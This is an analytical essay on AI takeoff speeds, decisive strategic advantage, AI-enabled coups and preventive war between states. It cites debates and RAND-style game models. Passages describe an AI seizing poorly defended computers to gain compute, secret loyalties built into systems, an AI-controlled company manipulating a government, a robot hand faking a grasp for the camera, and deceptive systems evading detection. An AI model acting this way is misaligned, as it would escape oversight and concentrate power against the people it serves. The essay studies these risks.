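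Who proved a result first is becoming a less useful basis for credit. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. The problem, a simpler algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Universities have traditionally rewarded whoever proves a theorem first, but a lead of a few hours is little evidence of who deserves a professorship. Chiang's solution, in which people earn their reputations by explaining results, already fits Blanc and colleagues, although they had also proved a theorem of their own.

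Blanc and colleagues could explain PSI's proof quickly because they had spent time trying to solve nearby problems themselves. If students no longer have a reason to work on such problems, fewer people may be able to interpret the next proof. Henry Bradford, another mathematician in the Proofs and Prompts collection, worries that bright young people will lose the incentive to spend years refining their skills. Wilton adds that open problems gave the subject long-term goals and a way to measure progress, so solving hundreds at once removes part of its structure.

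A department could still set old problems as exercises, just as physics students repeat famous experiments. This would preserve the skills but not the chance of being first, and losing that chance drives some of Chiang's scientists out of the field. djbinder compares mathematicians with professional Go players, whom the program AlphaGo surpassed a decade ago. Go players can keep competing with one another however strong the machines become, but once a theorem has been proved, nobody else can be the first to prove it.

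Mathematicians' reactions so far range from grief to delight. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied that anyone may try to solve an open problem, and that a ban would be unenforceable once ordinary subscribers have models this good. Moshkovitz imagined mathematics becoming heavenly for people with creative ideas, which AI could help them check. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, a researcher named Saha expected some colleagues to resist to the end, like John Henry, the folk hero who worked himself to death competing against a steam drill. These first impressions can't show how many people will leave the field, because a doctoral student who lost heart in October would hardly appear in any department's figures by December.

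Chiang's bleakest prediction, that humans would probably never again make an original contribution, has not come true. Humans still choose many of the questions, and Nicholas Williams notes in the same collection that forming good conjectures is part of a mathematician's work. Most of the problems OpenAI tried in October remained unsolved. It is uncertain how long this will last, because the models keep building on their own results. In October, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the work of multiplying large tables of numbers grows with their size, is at most 9/4. On 24 November it proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4, and therefore above 2. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had not expected proving the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP.

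### Mathematics as an easy case

Mathematics put institutions under less strain than most fields would. The jump was large but confined to one kind of work, and everyone else's ability stayed roughly the same. Few proofs require laboratory work, so results could be both discovered and checked quickly, whereas medicine has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Mathematicians could also take ten years to understand the October papers without anyone being hurt, but a regulator might not have that long to understand a new weapon. If journals, archives and university departments still struggled under these conditions, institutions with harder jobs would probably struggle more.

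Unlike most of mathematics, cryptography can produce theorems and algorithms that help someone read other people's messages or forge their signatures. In early December 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

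The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The two same-day proofs of VP ≠ VNP support her argument, since they show that rival companies can reach the same hard result at nearly the same time. A pause would still have some value if it gave defenders a few extra months, but replacing encryption takes much longer. In 2016, the US standards agency NIST began its search for encryption that quantum computers can't break, and it published the first standards in 2024.

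Chiang's editor could be calm because humans and metahumans were not competing. In cryptography, companies, criminals and governments do compete, and secrecy can keep experts from seeing a result they could understand. Cryptographers outside the two companies can't design a replacement for a broken method until someone tells them it is broken.

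## One small group jumps ahead of everyone else

A company that could secretly break everyone's encryption would be far ahead in one skill, but in a better-known thought experiment, one small project gets far ahead in nearly every skill. In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a version by the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that it would happen. One AI system and the small team behind it start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. They find and apply a big innovation in software design, and the system soon outperforms the rest of the world. In the most extreme version, which Hanson attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Foom Debate, Again*, the machine sits unnoticed in a basement and the change takes a weekend.

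Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, calls the start of this story "brain in a box", a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. He explains it in the podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). For years there are only narrow AI systems, which diagnose diseases from images or drive cars, and the world changes little. Then, within a month or even a day, one project has a single system about as intelligent as a person in most respects. Garfinkel treats the leap from there to superintelligence as a separate step, because either step could happen without the other.

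### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this case in late 2008 on a blog they shared. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts as a book. ("Foom" is a sound effect for an intelligence explosion.)

Yudkowsky began with the history of life. Natural selection produced cats and brains, but its products rarely changed how natural selection itself works. Sex is one of the few exceptions. People later produced writing and science with much the same brains as the first farmers. In both cases, the process that makes the improvements stayed roughly fixed while its products got better. An AI that could rewrite its own program would improve the process itself, so each gain could make the next one easier.

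In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compares an AI improving itself to an investor reinvesting the interest on a bond. At 7 percent a year, $100 grows to $800 in a century if the interest is set aside, and to about $87,000 if it is reinvested. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall, because each improvement led to too little further improvement, or to improve very rapidly. He thought progress at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

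Yudkowsky also described sudden gains that could set off the process. Suppose an AI would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, but then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years become five, and later improvements also run on the larger hardware. Human ancestors took about five million years to grow brains five times as large, whereas a successful AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. He expected the real explosion when the AI could do AI theory as well as the people who write the textbooks.

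One commenter pointed out that the bond comparison is weak because compound growth can have any rate. Money at 7 percent doubles about every ten years, and a self-improving AI might improve no faster. In reply to a similar objection, Yudkowsky said that the range of speeds people can keep up with is narrow, so an AI would probably fall outside it. That argument would hold if the speed were random, but as another commenter answered, human engineers would do the early work and human suppliers would build the parts, which ties at least the early stages to a human pace.

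Hanson, an economist, imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help to build better versions of one another. UberTool keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, and described the closest real attempt. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

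Hanson also looked at how widely the benefits of earlier leaps had spread. He counted only three sudden, lasting increases in how fast human capacities grew, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Humans displaced their nearest rivals, but more groups shared in the gains from farming, and even more shared in the gains from industry. He attributed this mainly to better ways of sharing innovations. Modern companies copy what they can see of one another's work, and they buy from one another, so a winner's suppliers gain too. He therefore expected many people and companies to share the next leap. Three cases are few to base a trend on, however. Yudkowsky also thought Engelbart had failed because his tools did too little to make their makers more capable.

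The two men were arguing about speed and concentration together, but one can occur without the other. Suppose a project starts with a millionth of the rest of the world's capability and doubles its own every week. If no one else improves, it overtakes them in twenty weeks. If a rival is one week behind and doubles just as fast, the project is never more than twice as capable as that rival. Self-improvement explains why the project might grow quickly, but for it to end up far ahead of everyone else, its methods must also stay secret or be too hard to copy.

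So far, Hanson has been mostly right about who builds AI. The leading developers are large companies that spend enormous sums on computing and build on methods that many others discovered. He was less accurate about the kind of AI, since he expected the first human-like systems to be uploaded brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* cites this as one reason Hanson's position now seems less relevant, and describes how the researcher Paul Christiano took over arguing for gradual change.

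### How large a lead would be decisive

Bostrom calls the winner's lead a decisive strategic advantage. His definition, quoted in Sotala (2016), *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, requires a project to have advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project could have such an advantage and choose not to use it.

A group that jumps ahead has to keep its lead long enough to turn knowledge into power. A superintelligence might design better weapons in an afternoon, but somebody or something would still have to build them. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it had just 13 of them in 1947, and its four-year lead did not give it control of the Soviet Union, let alone the world.

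Nuclear weapons also make it much harder to dominate a country that has them. A surprise attack that destroyed 95 percent of a rival's 400 warheads would leave 20, enough to destroy the attacker's largest cities. The two guests on a podcast episode by Rodriguez argue that AI could make such an attack more effective but could hardly make anyone certain of success, because nobody can rehearse it on the real target. They think the most plausible method is a cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons. A rival that feared this might strike first, while it could still use its weapons.

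A small group could avoid most of these obstacles by taking over a state that already has a nuclear arsenal. It would then need to overcome only that country's institutions, which rely on many people being able to refuse.

### The people whose cooperation a ruler needs

Rival companies limit one another partly because employees can leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most of the roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Employees who change jobs also take know-how with them, which helps competitors catch up. If AI did the research, a company's leaders could ignore threats to resign, and fewer people would have know-how to take to competitors. The company would still need chips and electricity from others, so a jump in software alone would leave its suppliers with considerable power.

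Separation of powers depends on officials in a similar way. A court has no army and relies on clerks, police officers and bank employees to carry out its orders. Refusal can matter even when it fails at first. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. The two departures alarmed the public and Congress, and Nixon resigned ten months later. An obedient AI system would have carried out the dismissal without any resignations to alarm them.

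Soldiers who refuse orders are the last check on a leader trying to seize power. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 legislators had met there and voted to end martial law. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out and that he had not done so. Robots that obeyed only the president could have cleared the chamber before the vote.

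*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, describes three ways a few people, or even one, could seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that pass their security tests, and armies and ministries would then install them. Or a few insiders could use exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to gain enough power for a coup.

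A sudden jump mainly makes the last of these routes easier. When the brain in the box is finished, soldiers still carry guns and civil servants still process payments, so its owners would have to hack, bribe or persuade their way to control. The other two routes need governments to have installed AI widely, which takes years and happens largely in public. Gradual progress therefore gives people more time to notice the danger, but also more time to hand AI the jobs in which they could have refused to help.

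Davidson and colleagues recommend rules that stop AI systems from helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the best systems for several independent parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one provider. This last measure seems especially useful, because corrupting one company's systems would not give someone control of the others. Audits are less dependable after a large jump, since the system may be much better at hiding a loyalty than the auditors are at finding one.

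### What changes if progress is smooth

Garfinkel supports work on AI safety, but he complains that the classic arguments assume a sudden jump without giving a reason to expect one. He could not recall any comparison in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* between the brain in a box and a more gradual path. On one such path, AI systems handle more tasks each year and each system becomes more general. By the time one of them can do everything a person can, it already does most things far better and has many capable competitors. The researcher Eric Drexler argues that specialised systems might instead handle most tasks, because they often outperform general ones.

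In 2020 Garfinkel put the chance of a very large jump below 10 percent, and called the number somewhat made up. He saw at least a one in three chance that the world would eventually change far faster than it does now, but he expected the acceleration to be gradual enough for people to adapt. If courts can't keep up with the compressed century, there is reason to doubt that people would adapt, since even a smooth acceleration can end at a pace courts can't match.

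If progress were smooth, people could extrapolate from trends and have some institutions ready. Garfinkel concedes that foresight is not enough, as climate change shows, but waking up one morning to a completely different climate would be worse. Developers would also see small failures before large ones. In one experiment, for example, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping the object. People could also use each generation of AI to help check the next.

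Howie Lempel, who interviewed Garfinkel, asked whether a truly intelligent AI would avoid giving any warning. Garfinkel replied that less competent deceivers should appear first, and that people would probably catch some of them. This is a good reason to expect warnings, but developers also have to respond to them well. If developers correct only the deceptions they catch, they may end up with systems that deceive them undetected.

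Events since the interview count against the first part of the brain-in-a-box story, in which the world looks ordinary until superintelligence arrives. AI systems have proved the Riemann hypothesis and helped to overwhelm arXiv while still falling short of people at other work. A project could still make a large leap later from an advanced starting point.

### How much a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that the leader may not always have close rivals, even if progress is smooth. He accepted Christiano's expectation that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, but still saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would be able to take over the world.

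Kokotajlo's argument starts with military history. Iron steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could easily defeat those built thirty years earlier. He concludes that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. As an example, he imagines all of 1939 Germany being moved to 1910. This example is weaker than the one about ships, because Germany would have lost the trading partners who supplied its army.

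If progress speeds up, a shorter lead should be worth as much:

lead at the old pace = lead on the clock × speed-up

| Lead on the clock | Worth if progress is 10 times faster | Worth if progress is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 300 years |

When progress is ten times faster, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo equates the same lead with 15 to 150 years, but that would require progress to be 30 to 300 times faster. By the thirty-year standard, a six-month lead would be decisive only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

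A project could lead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's model, every project can use all published ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead of each of the others. He expected secrets to last because spies and disloyal employees would still work at human speed. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but one company has far fewer people to watch than a whole economy.

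Rivals could share their research to catch up. Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. That obstacle would be much smaller once AI systems did the research, because two companies could pool their researchers by copying files.

A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is short for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the rivals gain 100 ideas a year and the leader has 50 that they lack, which puts them six months behind. If everyone's research then becomes ten times faster, the rivals can find 50 ideas in 18 days. The lead shrinks to 18 days, which allows only as much progress as six months did before the speedup. To stay six months ahead, the leader would need 500 secret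 ideas.

The table is therefore correct only for a lead that remains after the speed-up. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. The same is true of the projects if each relies entirely on its own discoveries. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

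A decisive lead therefore depends heavily on how much of the important research one project does itself. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of it at the start of a several-year takeoff would probably be doing enough. He also thought a decisive lead was probably more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth, because leaks would not speed up as much as research. He expected the company, probably already taken over by its own AI systems, to gain control of the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some trickery rather than by fighting it.

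### How far apart the leading developers are

The leading developers' publications give only rough clues to the gaps between them. Anthropic and OpenAI looked nearly level in mathematics when they released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. Even if progress became 100 times faster, a one-day lead would equal little more than three months of progress at the earlier pace, far short of Kokotajlo's thirty years. But a company can hold back a finished proof until a rival publishes, so release dates don't show who was ahead or by how much.

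Two companies that are equally good at mathematics could be far apart in hacking or weapons design, and outsiders cannot easily tell. A gap in hacking would matter more, since a cyberattack may be the most plausible way to disable a nuclear arsenal. If one company stayed six months ahead in hacking alone while progress became 100 times faster, its lead would equal 50 years of progress at the earlier pace.

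Testing the models that each company sells would not settle whether one company has jumped ahead, because its strongest models may be unreleased. Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model each company can run. If two companies have equally good models and one has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many AI researchers.

Followers catch up partly because leaders sell their models, publish some of their methods and lose employees to competitors. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the transition and keep their innovations to themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have already restricted access to their cryptography findings, though for safety reasons. If one company stopped releasing its best models altogether, its real lead could grow to a year or more while its position in the public rankings stayed the same or fell.

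## When a state expects its rival to jump ahead

Governments may find it as hard as the public does to tell which AI developer is ahead, and they may have to act before they know. Suppose a country's leaders believe that a rival will have superintelligence within a year and could then dictate terms to them. They could wait, or they could attack the rival's data centres while an attack might still succeed. Such an attack is called preventive because the attacker strikes now, expecting to be weaker later.

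Political scientists developed the theory of preventive attacks by studying armies, railways and nuclear weapons. The theory depends mainly on how far and how fast power shifts, so it also applies to a jump in AI.

### Why rivals would usually rather settle

War destroys things the winner would have liked to keep. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, one of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over it, and the war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. The stronger state can expect 60 percent of 80, or 48, from fighting, and the weaker one can expect 32. Any agreement that gives the stronger state between 48 and 68 leaves both at least as well off as war would. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational leaders who understand this ever fight.

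Fearon gave three possible reasons why states go to war instead of reaching a bargain. Leaders may disagree about who would win, because each side has military secrets and a motive to exaggerate its strength. They may be fighting over something they can't divide, such as a holy site. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later gain the power to break it and can't credibly promise not to.

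Another political scientist, Robert Powell, narrows this list in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Two states in a dispute over something they can't divide could avoid the losses of war by holding a lottery that gave each the same chance of winning as a war would. But the loser might refuse to hand over the prize, so this is also a commitment problem.

Powell also argues that secrets explain less about why states fight than scholars had assumed, because learning more about a rival can make a state more willing to fight. In 1939, British leaders grew more certain of what Hitler wanted and concluded that they could not accommodate him. Better intelligence about a rival's AI could calm a frightened government or confirm its fears.

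### How an expected loss of power can cause a war

Suppose two states divide a pie of size 1 every year, and a war would give the winner all the pies from then on. Each state values next year's pie at δ times this year's, where δ is a number below 1, so all the pies together are worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). The declining state would win a war with probability p this year, but only p − Δ from next year on. Fighting costs it c, once. Its two options are then worth

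attack now: p/(1 − δ) − c

wait: 1 + δ[(p − Δ)/(1 − δ) − c]

The 1 in the second line is the whole of this year's pie, the most that the rising state can offer immediately. The rest assumes that the rising state will later concede only what the declining state could get by fighting at that point. It could promise more today, but nobody could make it pay. Comparing the two lines, the declining state attacks when

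δΔ/(1 − δ) > 1 − p + (1 − δ)c

The left side is the value of the future pies that the state loses by waiting. The right side is the value of getting a larger share of this year's pie and delaying the losses from a war by a year.

If p = 0.6, δ = 0.9 and c = 1, all the pies together are worth 10, attacking is worth 6 − 1 = 5, and the threshold for Δ is 0.5/9, or about 0.056. If the declining state's chance of winning will drop by 0.5 within a year, a war next year would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. Waiting would therefore bring it one pie and nothing afterwards, so it attacks. If the same drop is spread evenly over 20 years, the yearly drop is only 0.025, which is below the threshold. The rising state can keep the peace by conceding 72.5 percent of the first pie and a little less each year.

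More frequent negotiation doesn't help. If the two states divided the pie every week instead of every year, the threshold would be about 0.053 a year, almost the same as before. AI advisers that found acceptable terms within minutes wouldn't solve the problem either, because the states can already find terms that both prefer to war but can't make those terms binding.

The threshold depends on an assumption about how stingy the rising state will be. Powell's (2004) *The Inefficient Use of Power* proves a more general result without that assumption. Bargaining must break down if the amount one side can secure by force grows, within one period, by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could secure by fighting now. If the rising state would also lose 1 from a war in the example, the shift must exceed about 0.26 to meet this condition.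 Between 0.056 and 0.26, peace is possible if the declining state can count on generous treatment next year. Above 0.26, even the most generous offer the rising state could credibly make is too small. A shift of 0.5 in one year is far above both thresholds.

Powell found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and political parties that, before losing office, make their policies hard to repeal. He was less sure how power could shift so quickly between countries, since differences in economic growth seem too small to cause a war in this way. A jump in AI might be large enough to do so.

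Some concessions make the problem worse because they are a source of power. Fearon's examples include the Golan Heights, high ground that lets its holder threaten the other side. Advanced computer chips could be similar. A country that supplied them to keep the peace would help its rival grow stronger and demand more.

### Why gradual change is only partly reassuring

The 20-year shift looks safe partly because a state with δ = 0.9 values a pie 20 years away at only 12 percent of one today. In 2015 the political scientist Colin Krainin showed that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist.

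Suppose both states are more patient, with δ = 0.99, so that all the pies together are worth 100. The declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.1 over 50 years, or by 0.01 a year, which is less than the roughly 0.024 a year that Powell's condition now requires. But in 50 years the rising state could secure 89 by fighting, which is worth about 54 today. That leaves at most 46 for the declining state in any peaceful settlement, while attacking now would bring it 60 − 1 = 59, so it attacks.

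Smooth progress in AI is therefore safer than a sudden jump only if it also limits how far power eventually shifts, or if leaders care mainly about the next few years. Leaders who expect an election soon may well think that way, but those who believe their country's survival is at stake may not.

This section has so far treated shifts in power as happening by themselves, but a government chooses whether to build a bomb or an enormous data centre. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that this choice makes war less likely when others can see it, because a government has no reason to start a project that its rival would notice and attack. If the rival might not notice, the government may be tempted to finish the project in secret, and the rival may then attack on suspicion alone. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was meant to remove weapons that Iraq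 turned out not to have.

By this reasoning, AI is a dangerous case, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what its computers are doing. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that nuclear programmes use distinctive facilities, whereas civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets.

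### Which side would attack over AI

The formula suggests that a leader may be quicker to attack than a laggard. With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, a state with a 90 percent chance of winning a war attacks if it expects that chance to fall by more than 2.2 percentage points in a year. For a state with a 30 percent chance, the expected fall must exceed 8.9 points. The stronger state has less to gain by waiting, because it already expects to win nearly everything.

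Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar ranking by considering three scenarios for how preventive wars might start. They conclude that war is unlikely, but think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A state with a monopoly also knows what AGI can do, while a state that is behind would have to start a war over a machine that might not work.

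History gives some support to both conclusions. The United States never used its four-year nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, although it knew the monopoly would end. Israel, widely believed to be the only nuclear-armed state in its region, did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But that was a single raid on one building in a country without nuclear weapons, and an attack on Chinese or American data centres would be far more dangerous.

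So far neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect a sudden defeat. Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr concedes that this could change if some single, profound threshold appeared.

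### Would nuclear weapons keep the peace?

In a chapter for the 2025 collection that RAND published with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Fearon argues that AGI would shift power between nuclear-armed states much less than people fear. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. It would be no easier to invade if AGI made the United States ten times richer.

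Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. With nuclear weapons, the conflict becomes more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue may then win even if it is weaker.

To escape this situation, a country with AGI would need either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's weapons. Such a strike has thousands of uncertain steps. If 1,000 of them had to work and each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the strike would have only a 37 percent chance of success. The other side could lower the odds further by using decoys or by moving its launchers according to coin tosses, which even a superintelligence couldn't predict without information it lacks. If AGI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the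 United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. An enemy could get around a perfect missile shield by smuggling bombs into the country.

The simple model leads to the same conclusion. In the example with δ = 0.9, attacking is worth 6 − c. If c, the damage that war does to the declining state, is more than five pies, attacking is worth less than the one pie the rising state can hand over today, so the declining state never attacks, however far its power will fall. A nuclear war could easily do that much damage.

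Fearon's argument is strongest when there is time to respond. Digging shelters and moving submarines takes years, and a sudden jump might not leave that much time. The attacker would also need time to build hardware, so a cyberattack remains the most worrying case. Fearon proposes isolating nuclear command systems more strictly from outside networks, which a government can do before any jump. He admits he has no answer to an AGI that could control the minds of the people running those systems.

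Leaders may also be afraid even if Fearon is right. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Faster development would shorten that period, but it would also make power shift faster, which causes the commitment problem, so transparency looks like the better part of her proposal.

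Fearon himself expects that AGI's worst effects on security would come from individuals and small groups, who could use it to make biological weapons or spread distrust. He suggests that the United States and China have a common interest in preventing this, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Some strategists want to make preventive action official policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, under which states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate through AI. They might secretly corrupt a model's training or physically damage a data centre. Because every state would expect this, none would try to seize a monopoly. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower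 could attack without being destroyed in return.

The proposal follows from the bargaining theory. If the rising state can't promise to behave well after the jump, its rival can try to prevent the jump and would lose much less through sabotage than through war. The proposal also fits Debs and Monteiro's argument that the threat of attack can deter a visible project.

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, soon published a critique. Mazarr later summarised its main objections:

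- Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.
- Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.
- A country that reached superintelligence before the attack came could block it, so the threat might encourage racing.
- Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and a misreading could start a war.

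Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which relied on neither side being able to disarm the other. MAIM works only if both sides are able and willing to strike first.

The lack of a clear threshold seems the most serious problem. A state can be deterred from crossing a line only if it knows where the line is, and AI companies improve their models all the time. Attacking early would mean attacking ordinary commercial research, but a state that waited for clear evidence might act too late. Covert sabotage avoids some of the danger of open war, but it usually only delays a project, so the saboteur would have to repeat it, risking discovery each time.

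Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects while they spread out and protect their own data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a related proposal, that the United States prepare to survive the transition whatever course it takes instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. A rival has less reason to attack data centres if doing so would achieve little.

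Mazarr suggests hiding parts of the AI infrastructure, which would make them harder to attack but also harder to monitor. Debs and Monteiro's reasoning implies that hidden projects are the most likely to provoke an attack on suspicion. Reinforcing buildings and keeping spare capacity would protect the infrastructure without adding secrecy. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, which makes promises much easier to keep than a sudden jump would.

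### Why both sides race even when they would rather not

RAND researchers have also used simple games to study the choice between racing and restraint. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each either develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first.

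Their main result is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 4. Two countries at the same pace have equal chances, so each expects 7. A country that accelerates alone comes first 80 percent of the time. AGI built in haste does both countries damage worth d. Each country's expected payoff is then:

| | Small damage (d = 1) | Large damage (d = 7) |
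|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 7 | 7 |
| It accelerates alone | 8 | 3.2 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 4.4 | −0.4 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 0 |

When the damage is small, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both get 6 instead of the 7 they would get if neither accelerated. When the damage is large, neither wants to accelerate first, but a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do so too, because it would get 0 rather than −0.4. A shared understanding of the danger can therefore make an agreement stable, but only if each country believes the other will keep it.

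Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds the option of sabotage. The United States and China would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds decisive new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. This is surprising for repeated rounds, which usually make cooperation easier. In the experiments on intelligence and cooperation, however, players stopped cooperating when the game was likely to end soon. A country that expects its rival to gain permanent control may think it is close to the last round. In Root's final model, dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, accumulate over time and could create conditions for cooperation.

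### Could the leading country promise restraint?

In the example with a one-year jump, attacking is worth 5 to the declining state. To match that peacefully, the rising state would have to hand over all of the first pie and 44 percent of every later one. After the jump, it would win 90 percent of wars, so it could stop sharing without much fear.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could make such a promise credible. They want it to convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival ("trampling"), but they don't expect it to share its wealth to this extent. A country that believed it was safe from trampling would have much less to lose by waiting.

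A jump could make present incentives irrelevant. The United States could pledge a sum that seems huge today, but AI might make the country so rich that it would hardly miss the money. The country's intentions could also change. A president might sincerely promise restraint and then lose an election, or might enjoy overwhelming power more than expected.

Patell and Guest compare several ways to support a promise. Spending money to show good intentions works badly because an aggressive state would have even more reason to pay, since being left alone until it was ready would give it the chance to dominate everyone. Public promises do more, since breaking them would damage the country's reputation, but a dominant country might not care much about that. A more promising method is for the United States to place valuable assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its word. However, the assets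 would have to be worth more than world domination, and someone would have to be able to keep them from a superpower.

The strongest guarantee would make it impossible for the leading state to violate another country's sovereignty. Developers could try to train AI systems to refuse to help with such violations, but at present people can often get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent. Foreign governments would also need proof that no secret systems lacked this restriction, and that the permitted systems would not help to build unrestricted successors. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that the military could use.

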